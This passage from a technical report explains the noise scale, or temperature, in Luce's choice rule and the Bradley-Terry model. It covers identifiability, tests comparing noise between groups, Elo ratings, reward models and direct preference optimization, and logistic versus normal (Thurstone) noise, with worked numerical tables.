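As γ approaches zero, the magnitude of Δ/γ grows without limit, so P approaches one if Δ is positive and zero if Δ is negative. In the limit, the chooser always takes the better option. As γ grows without limit, Δ/γ approaches zero and P approaches one half, whatever the utilities. In machine learning, where γ is usually called temperature, *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves the same limits for the softmax function, which is Luce's rule.

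The choice probabilities approach their small-γ limit much faster than their large-γ limit. For small γ, the probability of choosing the worse option is roughly exp(−Δ/γ), which is about 1 in 22,000 when Δ = 1 and γ = 0.1. For large γ, the probability of choosing the better option exceeds one half by roughly Δ/(4γ), which is 2.5 percentage points when Δ = 1 and γ = 10.

The model excludes both noise-free choice and unlimited noise. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, assume that the scale is positive and finite. They point out that Luce's representation requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, and that noise-free choice violates this condition. With unlimited noise, the choices would carry no information about the utilities.

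At every γ between these extremes, the option with the higher utility has a probability above one half, because dividing Δ by a positive number cannot change its sign. Options with equal utilities stay at σ(0) = 1/2 however small γ becomes. A tiny difference in utility can move the probability far from one half, but only when the noise is tiny too. If Δ is 0.01, the better option reaches 99 per cent only when γ falls to about 0.0022.

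This guarantee covers a single chooser; in a population whose members have different utilities, a change in γ can change the majority's favourite.

### What setting γ to one does

When γ equals one, the divisor drops out, so an option's strength is exp(u), the probability is σ(Δ), and one unit of utility is one unit of log-odds. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by 2.72, and raising Δ from zero to one raises the probability from 50 to 73 per cent. Authors often set γ to one for this convenience. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, model how people compare answers from a language model. They first write the probability with a general scale, then set the scale to one "for simplicity".

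The noise on each option has variance π²γ²/6, so a scale of γ = 1 gives a variance of about 1.645, not one. The noise difference has twice that variance, about 3.29. At this scale, an option with a utility advantage of one unit has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. Setting the variance of each option's noise to one requires γ = √6/π, or about 0.78, and raises that chance to 78 per cent. Setting the variance of the noise difference to one requires γ = √3/π, or about 0.55, and raises it to 86 per cent. The meaning of "one unit of utility" therefore depends on which quantity the author has set to one.

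None of these conventions describes the chooser, because each only fixes the unit of utility. Multiply every perceived utility by the same positive number c. The larger of two perceived utilities is still the larger, so every choice stays the same. A Gumbel variable with location u and scale γ turns into one with location cu and scale cγ, and the formula gives the same answer as before:

σ(cΔ/(cγ)) = σ(Δ/γ)

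EPFL's slides conclude that fixing the variance of the noise amounts to fixing the scale of utility. Li and Xu use the same invariance to justify setting the scale to one in most of their examples.

If we divide everything by two for the pair with utilities 3 and 1 and noise of scale 2, we get utilities 1.5 and 0.5 and noise of scale 1, and the first option still wins with probability 0.731. The utility difference has halved only because the new unit is twice as large. Similarly, a chooser whose γ is 1 when utility is measured in dollars has a γ of 100 when it is measured in cents.

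Raising γ while the utilities stay fixed makes choices noisier and moves their probabilities closer to one half, but if the utilities rise in the same proportion, only the unit changes and the probabilities stay the same. γ therefore cannot be determined from choices alone. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists, which matters when someone applies a fitted model in a particular context.

A scale of one describes the chooser only if the unit of utility is fixed in some other way. If utility is in dollars, γ = 1 means that the chooser picks an option with a one-dollar advantage 73 per cent of the time, which could be false. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalizing AI models, fixes the unit by requiring a person's preference weights to sum to one. The scale, which the paper calls the temperature, can then represent how consistent that person's choices are.

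### Three options

With more than two options, γ divides every utility in Luce's rule. The next table shows the effect on options with utilities 2, 1 and 0. Its last two columns give averages over many choices.

| Scale γ | Probability, u = 2 | Probability, u = 1 | Probability, u = 0 | Mean utility of the chosen option | Mean of the largest perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1.85 | 2.36 |
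| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.58 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.32 | 4.51 |

At γ = 1, for example, the exponentials of the utilities are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They add up to 11.107, and 7.389/11.107 is 0.665. Neighbouring options differ by one unit of utility, so the odds between them are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65 to 1 for the three scales, as in the first table.

As γ grows, all three probabilities approach one third. As γ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. Bierlaire shows that if several options tie for best, they share the probability equally in this limit. The exponential function is increasing, so the order of the probabilities always matches the order of the utilities.

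An individual probability can nevertheless rise and then fall as the noise grows. To see why, write L for ln Σ exp(uₖ/γ), so that Luce's rule becomes

ln pᵢ = uᵢ/γ − L

Differentiating both sides with respect to γ gives

dpᵢ/dγ = −(pᵢ/γ²)(uᵢ − ū), where ū = Σ pₖuₖ

The quantity ū is the mean utility of the chosen option. Increasing γ lowers the probability of options whose utility is above this mean and raises the probability of those below it. The mean falls as γ grows, so an option slightly worse than the best can start below the mean and end up above it. With utilities 2, 1.8 and 0, the second option has a probability of 0.27 at γ = 0.2, 0.42 at γ = 1 and 0.35 at γ = 10. A little noise raises its probability because the chooser sometimes mistakes it for the best option. With more noise, the chooser also picks the worst option more often, and the second option loses some of its gain.

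Noise also affects large sets differently from pairs. With two options, noise pushes the probabilities towards one half, where they respond most to a small change in utility. With K options, it pushes them towards 1/K, although they still respond most at one half. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* gives the example of a choice among 129 options, where P(1 − P) is about 0.008 at 1/K, compared with 0.25 at one half. A set this large therefore mostly lacks the increase in P(1 − P) that offsets extra noise in a pair.

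### The largest perceived utility

The last column of the table rises with γ, although the mean utility of the chosen option falls. The reason lies in the formula for the expected maximum. Like Bierlaire's composite rival, the largest perceived utility has a Gumbel distribution with scale γ and location γ ln Σ exp(uₖ/γ), where the sum now runs over all the options. Its mean exceeds its location by γγ_E, where γ_E is Euler's constant, so

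E[largest U] = γ ln Σ exp(uₖ/γ) + γγ_E

At γ = 1 the three options give ln 11.107 + 0.577 = 2.98.

The first term is γL. Multiplying ln pᵢ = uᵢ/γ − L by γpᵢ, adding up over the options and rearranging splits it into two parts:

γL = Σ pₖuₖ + γH, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Gao and Pavel (2017) note in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* that Luce's probabilities maximize Σ pₖuₖ + γH, where H is the entropy of the choice. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is. It is zero when one option is certain and ln n when n options are equally likely. A larger γ gives unpredictability more weight relative to utility.

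Differentiating γL with respect to γ gives L − Σ pₖuₖ/γ, which is H. The expected maximum therefore rises with γ at the rate H + γ_E, which is always positive. The H term comes from selection. The chooser takes whichever option looks best at that moment, which favours options with lucky draws, and wider noise makes those draws larger. At γ = 2, for instance, the chosen option has a mean utility of 1.32, but selection adds 2.04 to its perceived utility.

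The γ_E term does not affect which option is chosen. It arises because u is the mode of the noisy utility, not its mean, so increasing γ raises the average of every draw. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) and *A simple city equilibrium model with an application to teleworking* (2022) give the noise a mean of zero, which removes the term and makes the expected maximum γL.

With centred noise, a single option has an expected perceived utility of u at every scale, because there is no other option to choose. With two options of utility u, the expected perceived utility of the chosen one is u + γ ln 2. Gao and Pavel show that for n options, this expected value, γL, lies between the highest utility and that utility plus γ ln n. For the three options at γ = 2, the bounds are 2 and 4.20, and the value is 3.36.

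Whether a higher expected maximum benefits the chooser depends on what the noise represents. If it is a judge's misperception, the judge only thinks the chosen option is better, and actually gets that option's mean utility, which falls from 1.85 to 1.32 in the table. If the noise represents tastes that an analyst cannot see, the gain is real, because people with more varied tastes benefit more from being able to pick what suits them. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) leaves the noise out of the reward when it computes expectations, so a high noise draw can change what the user picks but does not count as a benefit.

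### Converting from the inverse scale

Many sources multiply the utility difference by a parameter a instead of dividing it by γ. Here a = 1/γ, so the results convert as follows.

| Quantity | With the scale γ | With the inverse scale a |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first option | σ(Δ/γ) | σ(aΔ) |
| Log-odds | Δ/γ | aΔ |
| Power applied to the odds at γ = 1 | 1/γ | a |
| Slope at Δ = 0 | 1/(4γ) | a/4 |
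| Difference for a 75% preference | γ ln 3 | (ln 3)/a |
| Strength, up to a common factor | exp(u/γ) | exp(au) |
| Variance of the noise on one option | π²γ²/6 | π²/(6a²) |
| Expected largest perceived utility | γ ln Σ exp(uₖ/γ) + γγ_E | (ln Σ exp(auₖ) + γ_E)/a |
| Certain choice of the better option | γ → 0 | a → ∞ |
| Coin flip | γ → ∞ | a → 0 |

Papers write the inverse scale as a, α, μ or λ. Gao and Pavel use λ and call it the inverse temperature. Li and Xu instead divide by the scale, which they write as σ, the symbol for the logistic function in this report. Dong and colleagues also divide by the scale, but write it as τ.

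The letter γ does not mean the same thing in every paper. In *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), which models people choosing between two stimuli, the noise has scale γ⁻¹, so that γ is the reciprocal of the one used here. In *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018), γ is a list of Bradley-Terry strengths.

The term "scale parameter" is also ambiguous. Stathopoulos, in *Logit with multiple alternatives*, uses it for μ, which multiplies the utilities, and normalizes μ to one. It is safer to check what happens as the parameter approaches zero. The choice becomes certain if the parameter is a scale and a coin flip if it is an inverse scale. The two conventions agree when the parameter is one, so a mistake goes unnoticed until it takes another value. For example, when the utility difference is one, reading μ = 2 as γ = 2 changes a probability of 0.881 to 0.622.

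## Can the scale be measured from choices, and how is it set in practice?

Choices alone cannot determine γ, because a chooser with large utility differences and a lot of noise can behave exactly like one with small differences and little noise. Choices can show how γ compares between two groups with the same utilities. γ can also be measured once something else, such as money, fixes the unit of utility. Otherwise, people who build rating systems and reward models pick a value by convention.

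### Two choosers whom no choice can tell apart

Suppose Anna and Ben each choose among three concert tickets. Anna's utilities are 4, 2 and 0, and her noise has scale 2. Ben's utilities are 2, 1 and 0, and his noise has scale 1. Dividing each person's utilities by their scale γ gives 2, 1 and 0 for both, so Luce's rule gives both the same probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If one ticket sells out, their probabilities for the other two are still the same.

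Anna's utilities and scale are Ben's multiplied by two, which is no more than a change of unit.

Yellott proves the general result, for any noise distribution and any number of options. Take two noise distributions F and G of the same shape, so that F(x) = G(ax + b) for some positive a and some b. A chooser with utilities uᵢ and noise εᵢ drawn from F picks option i from a set S with probability

P(uᵢ + εᵢ is the largest in S) = P(auᵢ + aεᵢ + b is the largest in S)

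because multiplying everything by a positive number and adding a constant preserves the order. The new noise term aεᵢ + b has the cumulative function

P(aεᵢ + b ≤ x) = F((x − b)/a) = G(x)

So a chooser with utilities auᵢ and noise from G has the same choice probabilities. Yellott shows that the mean and variance of the normal noise in Thurstone's Case V also can't be determined from choices.

Choices identify the ratio Δ/γ for every pair, since this ratio is the log-odds. Luce's rule predicts choices from any set using only these ratios, so once they are known, further choices add no information about γ. Choices also identify how one utility difference compares with another, because γ cancels. For example, Anna and Ben both find the step from the third ticket to the second as large as the step from the second to the first.

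### What a discount reveals

γ can be real without being identified. Suppose Anna's and Ben's utility for each ticket is its value to them in euros minus its price. Cutting the second ticket's price by one euro then raises its utility by one for each of them.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben, original prices | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Anna, ticket 2 one euro cheaper | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 |
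| Ben, ticket 2 one euro cheaper | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |

Ben responds more strongly because one euro is larger relative to his noise than to Anna's. The discount reveals this difference because we knew in advance how it would change their utilities. An observer who didn't know that could still claim that both have a scale of one and that Ben cares twice as much about a euro.

A change in γ can also show up in choices. Suppose Anna gets more time to think, and her γ falls from 2 to 1 while her utilities stay the same. Her log-odds double, and she picks the first ticket 80 per cent of the time instead of 67. An observer who sees her choices before and after can work out that γ has halved, but not what it was originally.

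### Comparing the noise of two groups

The same reasoning applies to two groups of people, or to two sources of data such as a survey and a shop's sales records. If both groups have the same utilities but different scales, γ₁ and γ₂, their log-odds for any pair are Δ/γ₁ and Δ/γ₂. Dividing the first by the second gives

(Δ/γ₁)/(Δ/γ₂) = γ₂/γ₁

The unknown utility difference cancels. On a graph of one group's log-odds against the other's, every pair of options falls on a straight line through the origin whose slope is the ratio of the scales.

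For example, suppose 60 people in each group compare option A with option C, and option B with option C.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to C | 54 of 60 (odds 9 to 1) | 45 of 60 (odds 3 to 1) |
| Prefer B to C | 48 of 60 (odds 4 to 1) | 40 of 60 (odds 2 to 1) |

In both rows, the odds in group 2 are the square root of the odds in group 1, so the log-odds are half as large. If the groups share their utilities, group 2 has twice the noise of group 1.

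One pair of unequal options is enough to calculate the ratio of the scales. A second pair tests the assumption that the groups share utilities, because both pairs must then give the same ratio. If group 2 had preferred C to A, no ratio of scales could have explained it. Matching ratios don't prove that the utilities are shared, however. By Yellott's theorem, choices cannot rule out that the groups are equally noisy and the members of group 2 care half as much about every difference.

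### The Swait and Louviere test

Real data contain sampling error, so the ratios never agree exactly. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test in 1993 that allows for this, and market researchers still use it to compare, say, men with women or one country with another. Sawtooth Software's *Statistical Testing*, a chapter from a handbook on survey analysis, sets out the procedure. The analyst fits four models based on Luce's rule:

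1. Group 1 alone.
2. Group 2 alone.
3. Both groups together, with the same utilities and the same scale.
4. Both groups together, with the same utilities but a separate scale for group 2.

To fit the fourth model, the analyst multiplies group 2's data by a positive constant, refits, and keeps adjusting the constant until the fit stops improving. The constant is group 2's inverse scale relative to group 1's, or γ₁/γ₂.

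Each model has a log-likelihood, LL, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed choices. Values closer to zero mean a better fit. The first step of the test compares the fourth model with the two separate ones:

A = −2[LL₄ − (LL₁ + LL₂)]

If A is large, stretching one group's utilities cannot turn them into the other's. The analyst concludes that tastes differ, and stops. If A is small, the second step asks whether the separate scale was needed:

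B = −2(LL₃ − LL₄)

In the example, fitting the two groups separately gives log-likelihoods of −49.53 and −71.93, for a total of −121.46. The fourth model has the same total because the two groups' log-odds are exactly proportional, so statistic A is zero. The third model must use the same probabilities for both groups, 0.825 for choosing A over C and 0.733 for choosing B over C, and its log-likelihood is lower, at −125.24. Statistic B is therefore 7.55. If the scales were equal, statistic B would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so the analyst rejects equal scales.

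The critical value for A depends on the number of utilities, K. Sawtooth Software gives K + 1 degrees of freedom for this step. Counting the parameters gives K − 1, because the separate models have 2K in total and the fourth model has K + 1. The difference matters most when K is small. With two utilities, as in the example, the 5 per cent critical value is 3.84 with one degree of freedom and 7.81 with three.

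A difference in scale is easier to believe when all the data come from the same people, because their tastes are then probably the same throughout. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, surveyed people this way about how they travel. Each respondent answered four types of question, which differed in whether the design and the layout treated names such as "car" and "taxi" as headings or as one attribute among others. The study found that these differences had no statistically significant effect on the estimated coefficients.

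### Different tastes or different noise?

There is less reason to assume shared tastes when the two groups are made up of different people. Sawtooth Software points out that the test can also never show that two groups differ in both tastes and noise, because a large A ends the procedure before the scales are compared. This happened in *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention*, a survey in South Africa and Zimbabwe. The test gave a chi-square of 44.47 for a difference in preferences between the countries, so the researchers could not test for a difference in scale and analysed each country separately.

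An analyst can still estimate a ratio of scales by assuming that the groups share some preferences and letting the rest differ. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research* does this for respondents in Scotland and Sweden. It assumes that both countries' respondents cared equally about the purpose of the research, because the coefficients for this attribute did not differ significantly between the countries in a model without separate scales. This choice is somewhat circular, because such a model compares u/γ, not u, so similar coefficients suggest similar tastes only if the scales are already similar. An attribute picked this way will tend to give a ratio close to one.

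*Comparing internet and face-to-face surveys as methods for eliciting preferences* (Saloniki, Malley and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the shared part matters. The researchers asked 500 people in face-to-face interviews and 1,001 people online to imagine needing help with everyday life. Each respondent saw eight scenarios, each with eight statements about matters such as safety, food and social contact, and picked the best, worst, second-best and second-worst statement in each scenario. That made 32 choices per person and 48,032 in all.

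Saloniki and colleagues assumed that both groups attached the same value to having full control over one's daily life rather than none, and that a statement's position on the list affected both groups equally. On these assumptions, the online group's inverse scale was 0.870 times the face-to-face group's, so its γ was about 1.15 times as large. If the face-to-face group chose one of two options 73 per cent of the time, an online group with the same tastes would choose it about 70 per cent of the time.

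The ratio depends on which value the researchers assume the two groups share. Being able to spend one's time as one wants had a utility of 3.699 face to face and 4.156 online, relative to having no control over daily life. Multiplying the online figure by 0.870 gives log-odds of 3.62, nearly the same as the face-to-face figure. If the researchers had assumed that the two groups valued this control equally, the ratio would have been about 0.98 and the extra noise would almost have disappeared. The same calculation for having as much social contact as one wants gives about 0.85.

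Saloniki and colleagues then let tastes depend on characteristics such as age, income and experience of care, and let the scale depend on education, time taken and whether the choice was for best or worst. In this second model, which used a slightly smaller sample, the online group's inverse scale moved to 0.905, and the number of significant differences in taste fell from 15 to 5 out of 30. People without a degree gave noisier answers, as did people who rushed.

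The problem is harder when the analyst doesn't know which characteristics cause noise to differ between individuals. Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that differences in noise then cannot be separated from differences in preferences. They use a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. A person with little noise has large coefficients on both time and cost, because γ divides both coefficients. If people differ in noise, the two coefficients will be positively correlated across people. The same correlation will appear if people who hate delays also tend to hate paying.

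Hess and Rose fitted a five-parameter model for each explanation, using lognormal distributions for all the quantities that varied between people. The model with correlated tastes and no separate variation in scale reached a log-likelihood of −9,326.70, and the model with uncorrelated tastes and a scale that varied between people reached −9,326.45. The product of two lognormal variables is itself lognormal, so the two models describe the same distribution of coefficients, and Hess and Rose attribute the small gap to simulation error.

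They also show how easily an analyst could mistake differences in taste for differences in noise. Compared with a model in which all travellers are identical, a model in which they differ only in noise improves the log-likelihood by 1,121 with one extra parameter. But the second model can represent differences between people only through the scale, so it attributes any variation in tastes to the scale, and the improvement is not strong evidence that people differ in noise.

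Hess and Rose exempt from their objection comparisons such as Swait and Louviere's, in which a known characteristic accounts for the difference in scale, but they warn that unmodelled differences in taste can distort these too. Relative noise can therefore still be measured, but the result is only as reliable as the reasons for believing that tastes are the same. Those reasons are strongest when the same people answer under different conditions.

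### Fixing the unit with money

The ratio of two scales does not determine either scale's value. To find that value, the analyst must know the size of at least one utility difference from a source other than the choices, usually prices. If paying one krone more lowers an option's utility by one unit, utility is measured in kroner, and the coefficient on price in the fitted model is −1/γ.

In the simplest model that Hess and Rose fitted to the Danish data, the coefficient is −0.0578 per krone, so the scale is 1/0.0578, or about 17.3 kroner. If two routes take equally long and one costs 10 kroner less, the odds on the cheaper one are exp(10/17.3), or 1.78 to 1, and travellers choose it 64 per cent of the time. The noise on each route has a standard deviation of 1.28 × 17.3, or about 22 kroner.

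The coefficient on travel time is −0.0365 per minute. Dividing it by the cost coefficient gives the value of saved time, 0.63 kroner per minute or about 38 kroner per hour. Both coefficients contain the factor 1/γ, which cancels, so in many studies of choice, analysts can estimate how people trade time against money without knowing the scale γ.

The figure of 17.3 kroner depends on the assumption that all travellers have the same tastes. If their tastes differ, part of the figure reflects differences between travellers rather than inconsistency in each traveller's choices. A krone may also matter more to a poor traveller than to a rich one, so two people who both have a scale of 17.3 kroner may not be equally noisy when the scale is measured in their own well-being.

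Analysts can also use market data to adjust the scale when they predict sales from a survey, since choices in a shop may be noisier than answers on a questionnaire. Sawtooth Software's *The Exponent (Scale Factor)*, a software manual, reports that leading researchers tend to find this, and that analysts who adjust the fitted utilities typically multiply them by between 0.3 and 0.8. This assumes that γ is between 1.25 and 3.3 times as large in the shop as in the survey. With a multiplier of 0.5, a product that beats its rival in 88 per cent of survey choices would win 73 per cent of purchases. The adjustment also assumes that shoppers want the same things in both places, so it still faces the problem of telling tastes from noise.

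### Response times and careless raters

The way people choose can also indicate how strong their preferences are. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signs such as response times, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. The method is meant for training AI systems on human comparisons, where each pair often gets only one answer, so its win rate can't be measured.

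Some people respond more slowly than others, so the method compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one person. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and fits utilities so that faster choices have larger utility differences. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, the fitted utilities will put B above C, even though nobody compared B with C. In simulations, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent as much data.

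The rankings help recover the relative sizes of utility differences, but not their unit. Doubling every difference leaves their order unchanged, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that rankings of this kind identify utility only up to a linear transformation. The method links utility differences to the rankings using Luce's rule without a scale parameter, so it also sets the noise scale in the rankings to one.

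Raters may differ in care as well as in speed. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater a quality q between zero and one. With probability q the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise the rater flips a coin. With γ set to one, the probability of choosing the first option is

qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)/2

A low q affects choices differently from a large γ. The table compares a rater who guesses a fifth of the time with one who never guesses but has a larger γ, set so that both raters have the same choice probabilities at Δ = 1.

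| Utility difference Δ | Guessing rater, q = 0.8, γ = 1 | Noisy rater, q = 1, γ = 1.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.957 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0.998 |

The noisy rater hardly ever gets an easy comparison wrong, but the guessing rater gets one in ten wrong however easy the comparison is. Rescaling the utilities cannot reproduce this constant error rate, so easy comparisons can reveal q. For small Δ, the probability is about 1/2 + qΔ/4, which depends only on the product of q and Δ, so close comparisons cannot separate the two.

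Aczel and colleagues' fitting method weights each answer by the probability that it was not a guess. Suppose a rater with q = 0.8 compares two items, one of which should win 90 per cent of the time. If the rater picks the favourite, the weight is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10), or 0.88. If the rater picks the other item, the weight is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or 0.44. A surprising answer counts about half as much as an expected one, and a rater who gives many surprising answers gets a lower q.

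### Elo ratings

Many users of the Bradley-Terry model have no outside information about the unit and need none. In the common logistic version of the Elo system, which rates chess players, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

The power of ten 10^(d/400) equals exp(d ln 10/400). Comparing this with exp(Δ/γ) gives the scale, γ = 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 points.

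A lead of 100 points means odds of 10^0.25, or 1.78 to 1, and an expected score of 0.64. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and an expected score of 0.91. To convert utilities with γ = 1 into Elo points, multiply by 173.7. In Dykstra's taste test, product 2's lead of 1.569 over product 1 becomes 273 points.

The figure of 173.7 doesn't measure how much luck chess involves. Because γ is fixed, more luck would narrow the range of ratings instead. If a rule change made the game more random and halved every player's log-odds against every other player, a player who had led by 400 points would settle at a lead of 200 and an expected score of 0.76.

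### Reward models and direct preference optimization

Developers of language models use the Bradley-Terry model to learn from people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. They train a reward model to give each answer a score r, so that the preferred answer tends to score higher. The standard training loss for one comparison, −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), has no scale parameter, so it sets γ to one. The method of Kaufmann and colleagues reduces to this loss when it has no information about preference strength.

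If the raters' choices follow σ(Δ/γ), a flexible reward model with enough data learns u/γ, up to a constant for each prompt. If another team of raters has the same utilities but twice the noise, the rewards learned from their choices will be half as far apart.

This affects how far training changes the language model. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and p(y) the probability after training. Developers usually look for the p that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from p₀:

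Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

The penalty coefficient β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Splitting the logarithm turns this expression into Σ p(y)[r(y) + β ln p₀(y)] + βH, where H is the entropy of p. Luce's rule maximizes an expression of exactly this form, as Gao and Pavel note, with β in place of γ and the term in square brackets as the utility. The solution is therefore proportional to exp(r(y)/β + ln p₀(y)), or

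p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Direct preference optimization reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. It solves the last formula for the reward, r(y) = β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + constant, and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels, so developers can fit p directly to the comparisons. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted log-odds match those of the raters. For any two answers,

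β[ln(p(1)/p₀(1)) − ln(p(2)/p₀(2))] = Δ/γ

Dividing by β shows that the trained model satisfies

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(u(y)/(γβ))

The raters' noise, γ, and the developer's penalty, β, affect the trained model only through their product, γβ. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their utilities differ by one, and β is 0.5. If γ is one, the trained model gives the better answer 88 per cent of the time, counting only these two answers. If γ is two, the figure is 73 per cent. Reducing β to 0.25 brings it back to 88 per cent.

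Noisier raters thus have the same effect as a larger penalty, and both keep the trained model closer to the original. To set a penalty of a given size in units of utility, a developer would have to divide that size by γ, which cannot be estimated from the comparisons. Trying several values of β and keeping the one that works best adjusts the product γβ without requiring the developer to know γ.

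## How much do the predictions change if the noise is normal, as Thurstone assumed?

If the noise on each option is normal instead of Gumbel, most predicted probabilities change by less than one percentage point, as long as the two models use comparable units. Noise affects a choice between two options only through the difference between their noise terms. This difference is logistic if the noise is Gumbel and normal if the noise is normal, and the two curves have nearly the same shape. They diverge for very lopsided pairs, where upsets are rare and data on them are scarce.

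### Matching the two scales

In Case V, the first option wins with probability Φ(Δ/s), where s is the standard deviation of the noise difference. With Gumbel noise, the probability is σ(Δ/γ). To compare them, we need to choose s for a given γ, and there are several reasonable ways to do this.

| Rule for matching | Standard deviation s | Largest gap between the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Equal slopes at Δ = 0 | 1.596γ | 1.8 percentage points |
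| Smallest possible maximum gap | 1.702γ | 0.95 percentage points |
| Equal variances | 1.814γ | 2.3 percentage points |

The slope at zero is 1/(4γ) for the logistic curve and 1/(s√(2π)) for the normal, so the slopes match when s = 4γ/√(2π), or about 1.596γ. The variances match when s² = π²γ²/3. Matching the variances is the worst of the three matches because much of the logistic variance comes from the heavy tails. A logistic distribution with the same variance as a normal one is more concentrated near the centre, so its probabilities rise faster there.

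With s = 1.702γ, the largest errors in each direction are about the same size. The logistic probability is nearly one percentage point higher than the normal one when the better option wins about 72 per cent of the time, and nearly one point lower when it wins about 98 per cent of the time.

The same numbers appear as factors for converting between logit models, which use the logistic curve, and probit models, which use the normal. *Modeling and Analysis of Discrete Response Data* (2021) fixes the noise variance at π²/3 in the logit model and at 1 in the probit model, which implies a factor of 1.81. Zorn's *Four Reasons To Use Logit* (2016) mentions the widely used 1.702 instead.

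In fitted models, the best factor also depends on how lopsided the choices are. The two models give the same probability P when the factor equals ln(P/(1 − P))/Φ⁻¹(P), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This ratio is 1.60 when P is 60 per cent, 1.71 at 90 per cent and 1.98 at 99 per cent. London's lead of 0.421 over Paris among the Vienna students needs a factor of 1.61.

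Measuring utilities in Thurstone's unit, the standard deviation of the noise on one option, divides the factors by √2, so 1.702 becomes 1.20 and 1.814 becomes 1.28.

### Rare upsets

The next table shows how often the worse option wins as the utility difference grows, measured in normal standard deviations s.

| Utility difference | Normal | Logistic, s = 1.702γ | Logistic, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
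| 1s | 1 in 6.3 | 1 in 6.5 | 1 in 7.1 |
| 2s | 1 in 44 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 39 |
| 3s | 1 in 741 | 1 in 166 | 1 in 232 |
| 4s | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 906 | 1 in 1,416 |

At three standard deviations, upsets are 4.5 times as common in the logistic model as in the normal model when the logistic scale is chosen to minimize the largest gap between their predicted probabilities. At four, they are 35 times as common. Matching the variances instead reduces these ratios to 3.2 and 22. The difference in percentage points is tiny in every case.

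The ratios grow because the normal tail falls faster than the logistic tail. Far from the centre, the logistic probability of an upset falls roughly as exp(−Δ/γ), so each extra unit of utility divides it by the same number. The normal probability falls roughly as exp(−Δ²/(2s²)), so each extra unit divides it by a larger number than the one before.

Normal noise can produce logistic tails if the variance of the noise difference changes in the right way from one comparison to the next. Andrews and Mallows proved in 1974, as Zorn notes, that a logistic distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances. A judge with such noise would therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the occasional very noisy comparison would produce the extra upsets.

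The tails also affect how much one upset changes the fitted utilities. In the logistic model, the gradient of an upset's log-likelihood with respect to the estimated utility difference never exceeds 1/γ in size, however large the difference. In the normal model, the gradient keeps growing with the difference, so a single upset can move the estimates further.

However, tail data are hard to interpret, because occasional guessing can make normal noise look logistic. A rater who guesses in one comparison out of a hundred will get about 1 in 200 wrong even when the answer is obvious, which is more than the normal model's error rate at three standard deviations.

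### Predicting a third pair

A sharper comparison uses three options. Suppose we know how often A beats B and how often B beats C, and want to predict how often A beats C. The utility difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C.

In the Bradley-Terry model, as under the Choice Axiom, the odds multiply. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 in each case. The odds that A beats C are then 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.941.

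In the normal model, the numbers of standard deviations add up instead:

P(A beats C) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(A beats B)) + Φ⁻¹(P(B beats C)))

A probability of 0.8 corresponds to 0.842 standard deviations. Twice that is 1.683, which gives a probability of 0.954.

Neither calculation uses the size of the noise. If F is the curve for noise of scale one, an observed probability P reveals the utility difference γF⁻¹(P). Adding two such differences and dividing by γ to get the third probability cancels γ:

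F((γF⁻¹(P₁) + γF⁻¹(P₂))/γ) = F(F⁻¹(P₁) + F⁻¹(P₂))

The scale s cancels in the normal model in the same way, so the scales don't need to be matched first and the test compares only the shapes of the curves. Yellott proves that this rule for the third pair determines which sets of pair probabilities a Thurstone model allows, so pair choices can't distinguish two models with the same rule.

| A beats B, and B beats C | A beats C, logistic | A beats C, normal |
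|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.694 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.954 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.9995 |

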